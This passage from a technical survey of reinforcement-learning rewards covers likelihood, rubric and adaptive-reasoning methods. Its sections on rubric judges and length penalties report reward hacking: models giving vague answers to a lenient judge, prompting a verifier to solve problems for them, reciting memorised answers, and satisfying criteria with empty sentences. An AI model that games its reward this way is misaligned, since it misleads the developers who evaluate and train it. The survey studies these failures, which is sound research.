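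The model wrote no separate trace in these runs, so they can't show whether the reward encourages deliberation. The formula gives little reason to expect that it does, because a model can include the right words at the right length without deciding what the letter should achieve.

### How probable a trace makes the reference

Another group of methods uses the whole reference and scores the trace instead of the response. After the model writes a trace, the software adds the reference letter where the model's own letter would go and computes the probability the model gives to each token of the reference. A trace earns a higher reward if it makes the reference more probable.

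Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, derive a reward of this kind, which they call JEPO. The aim is to make the reference a as probable as possible for the request x. The model could arrive at a after many different traces z, so the overall probability is an average over traces:

p(a | x) = E_z[p(a | x, z)]

Training would ideally maximise the logarithm of this average, but a few sampled traces don't give an unbiased estimate of how to change the model to raise it. The average of the logarithms is easier to work with. Because the logarithm's curve flattens as it rises, the average of several logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, a fact known as Jensen's inequality:

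log E_z[p(a | x, z)] ≥ E_z[log p(a | x, z)]

JEPO raises the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the quantity it wants to raise.

Suppose the model writes one of two traces, each half the time. The reference has a probability of 0.20 after the first trace and 0.02 after the second. (A whole letter would have a far smaller probability, but the arithmetic works the same way.) The average probability is 0.11, and its natural logarithm is −2.21. The logarithms of the two probabilities are −1.61 and −3.91, which average −2.76. The bound is therefore 0.55 below the true value.

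The update has two parts. The first compares the traces, much as GRPO does. If the model samples both traces, the first scores 2.30 higher than the second, so training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. The other part of the update makes the reference more likely after each trace, as imitation training would.

The two sides of the inequality are equal when every trace gives the reference the same probability. *RLP* (2025), which uses the same inequality to train models to think before predicting the next token of ordinary text, notes that this happens when the model ignores its trace, so a tight bound does not show that the reasoning is useful. The bound also penalises poor traces heavily. Raising the second trace's probability from 0.02 to 0.04 adds 0.35 to the bound, while raising the first from 0.20 to 0.22 adds only 0.05, although both changes raise the average probability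 equally. Averaging the probabilities of several traces before taking the logarithm narrows the gap between the two sides. Averaging two at a time raises the bound in the example to −2.48, and Tang and colleagues found that such versions also trained better.

On MATH, Llama 3.1 models trained with JEPO matched models trained with a verifier, although JEPO uses no correctness score. Tang and colleagues then tried a harder dataset in which at least 40% of the training answers could not be checked by a program. Measured by the program's score, JEPO improved more slowly than verifier training, but it did slightly better when an LLM judge rechecked the answers the program had rejected. Training with the verifier when at least one sampled answer passed, and with JEPO otherwise, did well on both measures.

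On long mathematical proofs, JEPO raised the probability of the test set's reference proofs more than plain imitation did. Nobody graded the proofs the models wrote, so the result doesn't show whether the models write better proofs. The gain also depended on giving the imitation part of the update a large weight. Tang and colleagues suggest that a trace for a proof tends to be an outline, which leaves most of the writing to do. A plan for a letter does too, so a model might learn much of what it gets from a reference letter by imitating it rather than by planning better.

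### Easy and hard tokens

Most tokens in a letter are easy to predict from the ones before them. After "Dear Sir or", a model can predict "Madam" without any plan. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue in *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) that a likelihood reward can fail for this reason, depending on how it combines the tokens' probabilities.

Among ten tokens from the reference letter, nine easy ones each have a probability of 0.95 without a trace, and the hard one, which turns down the repair, has a probability of 0.05. A trivial trace raises only the easy tokens, to 1.00, while a useful plan raises only the hard token, to 0.50.

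| How the reward combines the probabilities | No trace | Trivial trace | Useful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.860 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Geometric mean | 0.708 | 0.741 | 0.891 |
| Sum weighted towards hard tokens | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.94 |

The arithmetic mean, used in the earlier method RLPR, gives the trivial trace and the useful plan the same reward. The geometric mean multiplies the probabilities, so one improbable token lowers the whole reward. The weighted sum multiplies each token's probability by −log of its probability without a trace. In all their versions, Wang and colleagues also subtract the reward for an empty trace and set negative results to zero.

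Wang and colleagues trained Llama and Mistral models on 200,000 ordinary requests with reference answers. Under RLPR, the two Llama models' traces soon became short and repetitive, while traces under the new rewards stayed long and were rated higher by an LLM judge. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the school arithmetic test GSM8K was 29% after imitation, 65% after RLPR and 76% with the weighted sum, so RLPR produced most of the improvement despite its poor traces. They name creative writing among the tasks that motivate the method, but none of their nine benchmarks tests it.

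*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) also rewards a trace for making the known answer probable, then tries to identify which parts of the trace deserve the credit. It shows the model the answer and recalculates the probability of each token in the trace. Tokens that become relatively more probable get a larger share of the reward, within limits that ensure no token in a good trace is penalized. A token could become more probable because it is a step towards the answer, or merely because it names the answer.

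They tested their method only on benchmarks with reference answers. It averaged 34.0% on seven mathematics and science benchmarks, against 31.5% for both a verifier and a plain likelihood reward. More than half of its lead over the likelihood reward comes from one 40-question competition, on which it solved four more problems. On four general-knowledge tests, likelihood rewards were more clearly ahead of the verifier, scoring 37.0% with the token credits and 36.4% without them, compared with 34.6%.

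### Traces that explode or collapse

*NOVER* (2025) applies a likelihood reward to a wider range of tasks, including translation and story writing. It measures the perplexity of the reference text after the reasoning trace, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. It then ranks the sampled traces and rewards either only the best one or all of them according to rank.

With only this reward and a format check, training failed in two ways. Some runs produced extremely long, garbled traces, and in others the trace shrank to a keyword such as the name of the question's subject. The paper attributes both failures to a growing mismatch between the model in training and the copy that calculates the perplexity.

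The formula may have contributed to the long traces. It divides the reference's average negative log-probability per token by 1 + log(trace length). If that average is 1, the adjusted perplexity is 1.20 after a 100-token trace and 1.13 after a 1,000-token trace, so the longer trace ranks higher even though it predicts the reference no better.

The researchers stabilised training by updating the scoring copy regularly, withholding the reward from badly formatted outputs, and adding a bonus for traces that were shorter and better than others in the group. With these safeguards, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.3% on seven task sets, compared with 38.9% when trained to imitate the references. On stories that explain social situations to autistic children, it scored 50.8% against 37.9%, though Alibaba's assistant version of the model scored 67.7%.

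Imitation did better than *NOVER* on questions with a false premise, scoring 29.7% compared with 23.4% on a test with such questions. For example, a question might ask what someone thought of a film that the others discussed while that person was away. The right response is to say that the question has no answer. The model hardly ever did so, which left reinforcement learning with little to reinforce, whereas imitation could teach the refusal directly.

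### When a good answer differs from the reference

A likelihood reward favours reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. Suppose the model's reasoning trace contains a plan to accept the repair if the shop pays for the floor. Some customers would prefer that, and the letter might be excellent. But the reference letter refuses the repair, and the plan makes that refusal less probable, so training discourages the plan.

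These rewards also don't measure the quality of the letter the model writes after its trace. Under *NOVER*, a trace that predicts the reference well earns a reward, and GRPO reinforces both the trace and the letter that follows, even if the letter is careless. JEPO and Native Reasoning Training instead train the model to write the reference after its trace, and don't reinforce the model's own letter.

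The problem already appears in mathematics, where a correct answer can be written in several forms. Tang and colleagues found that training with a verifier raised accuracy without making the reference answers more probable. The verifier accepts any equivalent expression, so the model could become more accurate by writing correct answers in other forms. Training with JEPO made the form used in the dataset more probable. In principle, a reward could add up the probabilities of all acceptable answers, but Tang and colleagues consider this too much computation even for mathematical expressions, and for an open-ended task such as writing a letter of complaint, it is impossible to list every acceptable answer.

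Using several references would help somewhat. Jiang and colleagues use three and take the best match for each key point. Zhang and colleagues call two likelihood methods, RLPR and VeriFree, unsuitable for creative writing because both methods assume a single correct answer. The story results in *NOVER* are some evidence that this verdict is too strong. Matching a reference can apparently teach a weak model something about what such stories are like, even if it penalises good alternatives.

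### Scoring against criteria

A criterion can describe what a good letter does without fixing its wording. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each request its own list of criteria c₁, c₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and combines them into one reward. With weights that add up to 1, a simple version is

r(x, y) = w₁c₁(x, y) + w₂c₂(x, y) + …

If the only criterion on the list is a match with the known answer, the reward is the same as in RLVR. Checklist rewards work similarly, usually with a language model as the judge.

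The score depends heavily on which criteria the rubric includes. Suppose a rubric for the complaint gives 0.3 for describing the damage, 0.2 for asking for a refund, 0.2 for politeness and 0.3 for explaining why a repair isn't acceptable. The planned letter scores 1.0. The unplanned one scores 0.7, if the judge accepts its mention of a refund as a request. Without the last criterion, both letters would get full marks. Even with it, politeness and a good description make up for the missing explanation in the weighted sum, so a letter that probably fails to get the customer a refund still scores 0.7. A rubric could instead give no reward to any letter that misses an essential criterion, but then most early attempts might score zero and GRPO would have little to compare.

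Language models often write the criteria, which is cheap, but the list may omit whatever the model would overlook. Experts can help write them instead. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) cites expert rubrics for evaluating professional reasoning and attempts at replicating research, and *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) proposes expert-guided rubrics for training agents. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (June 2026) describes QuRL, a method that collects criteria for each question from the web. For a complaint, a consumer-advice page might well supply the point about turning down the repair.

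The survey also reports a 2026 study in which combining verifiable rewards for questions with set answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. Another study it covers used rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss. Jiang and colleagues, however, found that a checklist reward did no better than a reward model, though they ran it with a small judge and as a baseline for their own method.

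A model may still exploit a judge that grades with a rubric. *NOVER* describes training runs in which language models graded answers to general reasoning questions. Under a lenient judge, the trained model learned to give rough ideas in place of precise answers, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 20.7% to 3.8%. A judge with a stricter prompt gave too few rewards for stable training. With a specially trained verifier, the model sometimes sketched the first steps and prompted the verifier to finish the calculation. The verifier then solved the problem and rewarded the model. Those judges had reference answers to compare with, which a judge of complaint letters would lack. A model might satisfy the criterion "explains why a repair isn't acceptable" with a sentence saying that, for the reasons given, a repair isn't acceptable.

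Another experiment in the same paper used criteria and had more encouraging results. The model wrote a story and then an assessment of it. The reward depended on how probable the story made a reference assessment based on six criteria, such as a positive tone and more description than instruction, so the story took the place of the reasoning trace. The score rose from 50.8% to 64.4% without any example stories in training, and people who compared 100 stories preferred the new versions on every criterion. The criteria improved the writing, but the experiment didn't train the model to deliberate, because it wrote no plan before the story.

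### The letter under each reward

These rewards would encourage planning the complaint under different conditions.

| Reward | When planning would pay | What else could earn the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | When the trace has to work out which letter deals with the repair offer | A guess, or a habit of the people who labelled the pairs |
| Pairwise judge | When the judge notices that a competing letter leaves the offer open | Anything that looks better side by side |
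| Keywords and style checks | Rarely | The expected words in the expected order |
| Probability of the reference | When the plan agrees with the reference writer's decisions | A trace that repeats likely phrases |
| Criteria | When a criterion covers the repair offer | A token sentence for each criterion |

For this letter, the best choice is probably a rubric with a criterion about the repair offer, ideally one that the rest of the letter can't outweigh. The rubric's author could word the criterion to accept either a refusal or a conditional acceptance. A careful pairwise judge might do as well without a list of criteria, but it would be harder to tell what it was rewarding. Keywords are useful mainly for checking that the letter includes the right facts.

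One advantage of the likelihood rewards over a rubric is that they score the trace directly. A rubric or a judge scores only the finished letter, so a model that learns to turn down repairs without thinking earns the same reward as one that plans. That suits a customer who only wants a good letter, but it may not satisfy a developer who wants the model to reason.

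## Training a model to decide when to reason

A model that has learned to reason often does so on every prompt. RLVR can make traces longer, and its reward doesn't penalize the extra tokens. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) gives the example of a small reasoning model that was asked, "Can you help me please?" and wrote three paragraphs about sounding friendly and keeping its reply open-ended before it offered to help.

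### Overthinking

Researchers call this habit overthinking. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from school arithmetic. A car travelling at 70 miles per hour overtakes one travelling at 60, and the model has to work out how far apart they will be after two hours. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1, wrote more than 2,600 tokens before answering 20 miles.

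To measure how much performance drops without reasoning, Zhang and colleagues inserted the end-of-trace marker as soon as the model began a reasoning trace, so it had to write its solution with an empty trace.

| Test | Accuracy with trace | Accuracy without | Tokens with trace | Tokens without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 87.9% | 85.1% | 682 | 283 |
| MATH500 | 90.2% | 80.6% | 3,674 | 697 |
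| AIME 2024 | 53.5% | 24.2% | 10,306 | 1,929 |

On the three easiest of the five levels in MATH500, accuracy was about the same with or without a reasoning trace, and on the easiest level it was slightly higher without one. Even at the fourth level, a trace raised the success rate on fewer than half of the problems. A 697-token solution without a trace still includes the working, so it isn't a fast answer. It leaves out the exploring and rechecking that usually come before the solution.

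The benefit also depends on the kind of task. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Prompting a model to reason step by step helped a lot in mathematics and logic but much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

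That was in 2024, before reasoning models were common. When Zhang and colleagues gave MMLU to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B a year later, it scored 63.4% with a reasoning trace and 51.2% without. The 1.5-billion-parameter version fell from 35.7% to 20.6%, which is worse than guessing among four options, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. A model trained to rely on traces can lose more without them than an ordinary model would, so the loss doesn't show that the questions require a trace. Similarly, some chat models scored lower when researchers only prompted them to think, but this doesn't show that a trace can't help with those questions.

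### When a trace is worth its price

The decision can be written as a simple rule. A model should reason if

expected reward with a trace − expected reward without one > price per token × extra tokens

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and each token subtracts 0.00002. Reasoning that takes 3,700 extra tokens then carries a penalty of 0.074. This is more than the expected gain of 0.05 if reasoning would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.90 to 0.95, but only about a seventh of the expected gain of 0.50 if it would raise the chance from 0.20 to 0.70.

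With this penalty on tokens, reasoning is worthwhile only if each thousand extra tokens adds at least two percentage points of accuracy. In the table above, a thousand extra tokens added about 7 points on GSM8K, 3.2 on MATH500 and 3.5 on AIME. If one mode had to be used for a whole test, reasoning would therefore be the better choice on all three, even for the school arithmetic in GSM8K, where the traces are short. Choosing the mode separately for each question can still save tokens, because on many questions the trace doesn't improve the answer.

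The model has to estimate how much reasoning will improve its answer before it has reasoned, which is difficult. How much improvement justifies a longer wait is also a matter of judgement. Someone checking a bridge design might accept a long wait for even a small improvement, while someone waiting for a chat reply might not.

### Penalising length

The most direct approach is to include the price in the reward. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, describe the version used for Kimi 1.5, a Chinese reasoning model. It compares the length L of each response with the shortest and longest responses to the same question:

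length score = 0.5 − (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

If the responses range from 400 to 2,000 tokens, the shortest gets +0.5, a 1,200-token response gets 0, and the longest gets −0.5. The algorithm adds a multiple of this score to the reward for correctness. A wrong response can lose points for length but can't gain any for being short.

Wang and colleagues found that length penalties can go wrong in two ways. In the first, which they call length collapse, responses shrink drastically while the reward keeps rising, because the model has learned to recite memorised answers instead of working them out. A penalty based on a cosine curve cut Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 responses from 536 tokens to 291, but accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 78.2% for plain GRPO. In the second, training collapse, length and reward fall together.

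Their alternative is a small reward model that rates how concise a solution is, from 0.1 to 1. This rating c counts only if the answer is correct:

reward = correct × [1 + α × c × (s + d)]

Here α sets the weight of the rating, and s shrinks during training. The term d is e raised to the share of correct responses in the group, so it ranges from 1 on questions the model never solves to about 2.7 on questions it always solves. Conciseness therefore matters most on easy questions. Compared with plain GRPO, responses were 19.9% shorter and accuracy was 8.1% higher in relative terms (about three percentage points).

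### AdaptThink

A length penalty shortens traces but usually leaves the model writing one for every question. Zhang and colleagues instead train the model to skip the trace when it can do so without losing accuracy. Their method, AdaptThink, gives each response the advantage

A = δ × 1{no trace} + r − r_ref

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r_ref is the starting model's average reward on the same question, and δ is a small bonus for skipping the trace. Training favours skipping if the success rate without a trace, plus δ, exceeds both the success rate with one and the starting model's.

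With δ at 0.075, this gives the same decisions as the worked example. Suppose the starting model, which always reasons, succeeds 95% of the time on an easy question. Responses with a trace then have an average advantage of 0, and responses without one have 0.075 + 0.90 − 0.95 = +0.025, so training makes skipping more likely. On the hard question, skipping has an average advantage of 0.075 + 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.425. Unlike a per-token penalty, δ doesn't depend on the trace's length, so it penalizes a trace of 10,000 tokens no more than one of 500.

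The starting model almost never skips its trace, so the algorithm can't compare responses with and without one. AdaptThink therefore chooses the first token itself. In half of the training responses it inserts the marker that ends the trace, and in the other half it inserts a typical opening word such as "Alright". The model writes the rest, and the algorithm corrects for the changed odds. Sampling both modes equally throughout training also keeps the model from settling permanently on one. With plain GRPO, MATH500 responses fell only to about 3,500 tokens and then grew, whereas with AdaptThink they fell below 2,000.

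The table shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model after training with different bonuses. The last two columns give average changes from the original model across the three tests.

| δ | Skipped on GSM8K | Skipped on MATH500 | Skipped on AIME | Accuracy (points) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.4% | 50.0% | 0.2% | +5.5 | −32.8% |
| 0.05 | 86.9% | 76.8% | 40.4% | +2.4 | −53.0% |
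| 0.1 | 91.7% | 90.4% | 83.5% | −0.5 | −64.5% |

Zhang and colleagues tried six settings, and in each one the model skipped reasoning least often on AIME, the hardest test, which is good evidence that it learned to judge difficulty. Much of the improvement in accuracy probably came from the additional mathematics training, because the improvement was largest with no bonus for skipping and shrank when a bonus was added. With the bonus, δ, set to 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.3 points and its responses were 40.1% shorter.

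On MMLU, which differs from the training problems in subject and format, both models skipped the reasoning trace on about 16% of questions and wrote responses 32% to 39% shorter. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for its method, which skipped the trace on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 questions and reasoned more often on AIME.

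### One token against thousands

A single token at the start of the response selects the mode, but ordinary GRPO treats it like any other token. When GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, the mode token in a 400-token response gets ten times the weight of the one in a 4,000-token response with the same advantage, regardless of which mode is better for the question.

*Thinkless* (2025) splits the training objective into choosing the mode and improving the answer. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) also trains the mode token separately from the rest of the response. Without this separation, a model can be hard to move from its default mode. *Ada-RS* (2026) tried to teach Qwen3-8B when to think before calling a software tool. DPO on simple preference pairs left the model thinking every time. Filtering the training samples with a reward that took length into account made it think far less often,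 with little loss of accuracy.

### Choosing how much to reason

Skipping the trace doesn't help with a question that needs one, though the trace may still be longer than necessary. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, keep AdaptThink's equal sampling and add a bonus that depends on length and difficulty. Before training, a reference copy of the model attempts each problem several times. Its success rate multiplied by 0.9 gives s, and the average length of its attempts gives L_ref. The reward is then

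r = correct × (1 + δλ) − s

with λ = 1 if there is no trace and λ = e^(−s × L / L_ref) if there is one. On a problem that the reference model always solves, s is 0.9. A trace of the usual length earns 41% of the bonus, and one half as long earns 64%. On a problem it solves one time in ten, the figures are 91% and 96%, so the model has little reason to cut its reasoning short.

Shim and colleagues compared several models, all based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B or a closely related model. A problem counts as solved here if at least one of three attempts is correct. Brackets show the average number of tokens per response. GSM-Plus consists of altered school arithmetic problems.

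| Model | GSM-Plus | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.4% (590) | 46.0% (14,195) |
| Ordinary RLVR (DeepScaleR) | 85.4% (1,358) | 58.0% (8,473) |
| AdaptThink | 83.6% (716) | 44.7% (5,806) |
| Thinkless | 85.8% (1,799) | 46.7% (11,023) |
| When2Think | 85.7% (1,052) | 56.0% (10,236) |

When2Think's main result is a 10-point gain on AIME over its starting model, with 27.9% fewer tokens. But DeepScaleR, which was trained on the same collection of problems with a plain reward for correctness, was at least as accurate on AIME and used even fewer tokens. When2Think reasoned on every AIME problem, so its choice of mode can't explain the gain. Its advantage over ordinary RLVR is on easier questions. On GSM-Plus, it matched DeepScaleR's accuracy with about 20% fewer tokens. On MATH-500, it reasoned about 20% of the time at the easiest level and more than 70% at the hardest.

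Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Dual Process Thinking for Efficient Large Language Model Reasoning*, let a model switch between fast and slow reasoning within one trace. Their method, ACPO, starts by teaching the model to put tags around fast and slow steps. For each of the 745 training examples, they had GPT-4 compare a long and a short correct solution to the same problem. Steps in both solutions counted as essential and received the slow tag, while steps that the short solution omitted or summarised received the fast tag.

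Reinforcement learning then estimates difficulty from the responses in each group. If a share p of them are correct, the length budget is

budget = p × (average length of correct responses) + (1 − p) × (length of the longest response)

Suppose the correct responses average 1,000 tokens and the longest response has 4,000. If six of eight responses are correct, the budget is 1,750 tokens, and if only two are correct, it is 3,250. The full reward weights correctness at 0.6, length relative to the budget at 0.3, and the share of fast steps on easy questions or slow steps on hard ones at 0.1. A correct response earns more if it stays under the budget, and a wrong response loses less if it goes over.

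ACPO cut the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's MATH 500 responses from 3,977 tokens to 1,405, while accuracy fell from 92.8% to 91.6%. On AIME, length fell from 13,254 tokens to 4,520 and accuracy from 55.5% to 52.8%. Plain GRPO with the same settings left the MATH responses at 3,700 tokens, so the special reward helped shorten them for this model. With Llama-8B, ACPO did worse on MATH than GRPO alone, producing 2,232 tokens at 87.4% accuracy compared with 2,172 tokens at 90.4%. The tags that label steps as fast or slow are weaker evidence of two kinds of thinking than the paper suggests, since the model writes both kinds of step token by token.

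### Answering first and learning to judge

In these methods, the model commits to a mode before it has an answer. *Thinker* (Chung, Du and Fu, 2025) instead has the model answer quickly first and then decide whether to continue, much as Evans and Stanovich describe reflection intervening after an intuitive default. The process has four steps, each with its own reward.

| Step | Token limit | What earns the reward |
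|---|---|---|
| Fast answer | 1,000 | A correct answer |
| Verification | 6,000 | A correct verdict on the fast answer |
| Slow answer | 6,000 | A correct answer after the fast one failed |
| Summary | 1,000 | The slow answer again, reached by steps the model might write in fast mode |

The verification reward has to stop the model from always giving the same verdict. If fast answers are right 80% of the time, correctly accepting one earns 0.2 and correctly rejecting one earns 0.8. Always accepting earns 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on average, and always rejecting earns the same. The summary step is meant to turn a long successful search into a short solution that the model can produce at once next time. In use, the model skips the summary and stops after verification if it accepts its fast answer.

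Chung and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 25.6% after ordinary training and 27.3% after training with the four steps. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the figures were 45.9% and 51.0%. Using only the fast step, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 25.2%, almost as much as after ordinary training, but the thousand tokens allowed for that step are enough for a fair amount of reasoning. Verification can take six times as many, so deciding whether to deliberate is sometimes the part that uses the most tokens.

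*JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also centers on verification, but uses it only as preparation. Qwen3-30B-A3B first trained for 145 steps to judge whether finished solutions to mathematics problems were correct, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions for each problem. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The model then trained for 105 steps with ordinary RLVR and no length penalty. The comparison model trained for 250 steps with ordinary RLVR.

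On five mathematics benchmarks, the model that judged first was 3.7 points more accurate on average (79.8% against 76.1%). Its responses were shorter by an average of 42% per benchmark, and average length fell 37%, from 23,400 tokens to 14,800. The largest percentage reduction was on MATH500, where length fell from 6,800 tokens to 2,000 and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. On five tests in other subjects, accuracy rose by 4.5 points, but length changed little overall and increased on two of them.

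Duo and colleagues suggest that a model which can recognise a bad line of reasoning abandons it sooner. Training a model only to judge reasoning didn't shorten its traces, which still averaged 22,400 tokens on AIME 2024. They became shorter once the model practised solving problems again. The method shows that traces can become much shorter without a penalty that risks length collapse, but it doesn't teach a model to choose between fast and deliberate reasoning.

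### Choosing without an answer key

All of these methods use known answers, and several also measure difficulty by how often the model gets a question right. Planning a week of dinners has no single correct answer, so it has no such success rate. Cheng and colleagues list this as a limitation of ACPO, and Shim and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work. A reward model's score can't simply replace the success rate, because a score of 6.0 doesn't show whether a meal plan was easy to write or whether more thought would improve it.

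*Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* trains a model to choose a mode by comparing scores for the same request. For each request, the model writes half of its responses with a reasoning trace and half without one (the direct mode). A rule scores the responses if the request has a definite answer, and a reward model scores them otherwise. A margin δ is added to the direct mode's average score, and the mode with the higher average wins. The reward from this comparison applies only to the token that selects the mode. A separate reward goes to the best response within each mode.

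The dinner scores used earlier show how noise affects this comparison. Direct replies averaged 6.0 and planned ones 6.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If planned replies must lead by a margin of more than 0.2 to win, the direct mode should win, because planning adds only 0.1 on average. But with four replies in each mode, the planned ones lead by more than 0.2 in about 39% of groups by chance. The reward depends only on which mode won, so a narrow win due to chance counts as much as a large one.

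The paper reports that its models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, outperformed comparable reasoning and ordinary models on both reasoning and general tasks while using less computation. It also reports how often a model picks the mode that a reward model scores higher, a measure that agreed well with the judgements of human experts. The training complicates these results because, before reinforcement learning, the models learned to reason from mathematics, code and science questions and to answer directly from simple chat requests. They may partly have learned to recognise the subject rather than to estimate how much a reasoning trace would help.

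Lou, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *AdaCoT*, describe a larger system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A language model first labelled each training request as needing reasoning or not, following written principles. In the final stage of training, which included open-ended requests and used a reward model, the score was

R = quality − α₁ × (reasoning missing) − α₂ × (reasoning unnecessary) − γ × (format error)

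where each bracket is 1 if the fault occurs and 0 if not. Changing the penalties changed how often the model reasoned. On average over 15 benchmarks, a version that reasoned 53.3% of the time scored 62.8, compared with 65.0 for one that always reasoned and 47.7 for one that never did. None of the adaptive versions quite matched constant reasoning.

A verifiable reward can stop a model from choosing when to reason. In an earlier stage of the same training, the model came to reason about almost everything after reinforcement learning on mathematics, where reasoning nearly always helps. Its decisions on 1,000 everyday requests agreed with the labels only 50.6% of the time. Lou and colleagues prevented this by leaving the token for this decision out of the mathematics updates, which raised agreement to 81.3%.

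With AdaCoT, a model reasoned on as few as 3.18% of requests in real user traffic, and its average response length fell by 69%. Quality was measured on benchmarks, most of which have set answers, rather than on this traffic. AdaCoT's labels also come from a language model's judgment of which requests need reasoning, whereas the hybrid-reasoning method compares responses written with and without reasoning. If the language model misjudged requests for meal plans, the penalties would teach the trained model the same mistake.

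### Effort settings in assistants

ByteDance offered a model through its cloud service that was trained with AdaCoT to decide when to reason. Other developers let the user decide, as with the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models in Halimeh and colleagues' shopping experiment. Qwen3 users can turn reasoning on or off with a control word in the prompt.

Raising such a setting is roughly equivalent to lowering the price per token in the decision rule. The setting lets users express how much a good answer is worth to them, which is information the model doesn't have. But a user who never changes it gets long traces on easy questions or lacks them on hard ones. The setting also works well with a model that adapts, because the user can set the price while the model estimates the gain.

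Turning reasoning off doesn't always produce a fast answer. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 problems in both modes. The model solved 63% of them with thinking on, averaging 11,394 tokens, and 24% with thinking off. It still averaged 4,062 tokens with thinking off because much of the reasoning had moved into the response.
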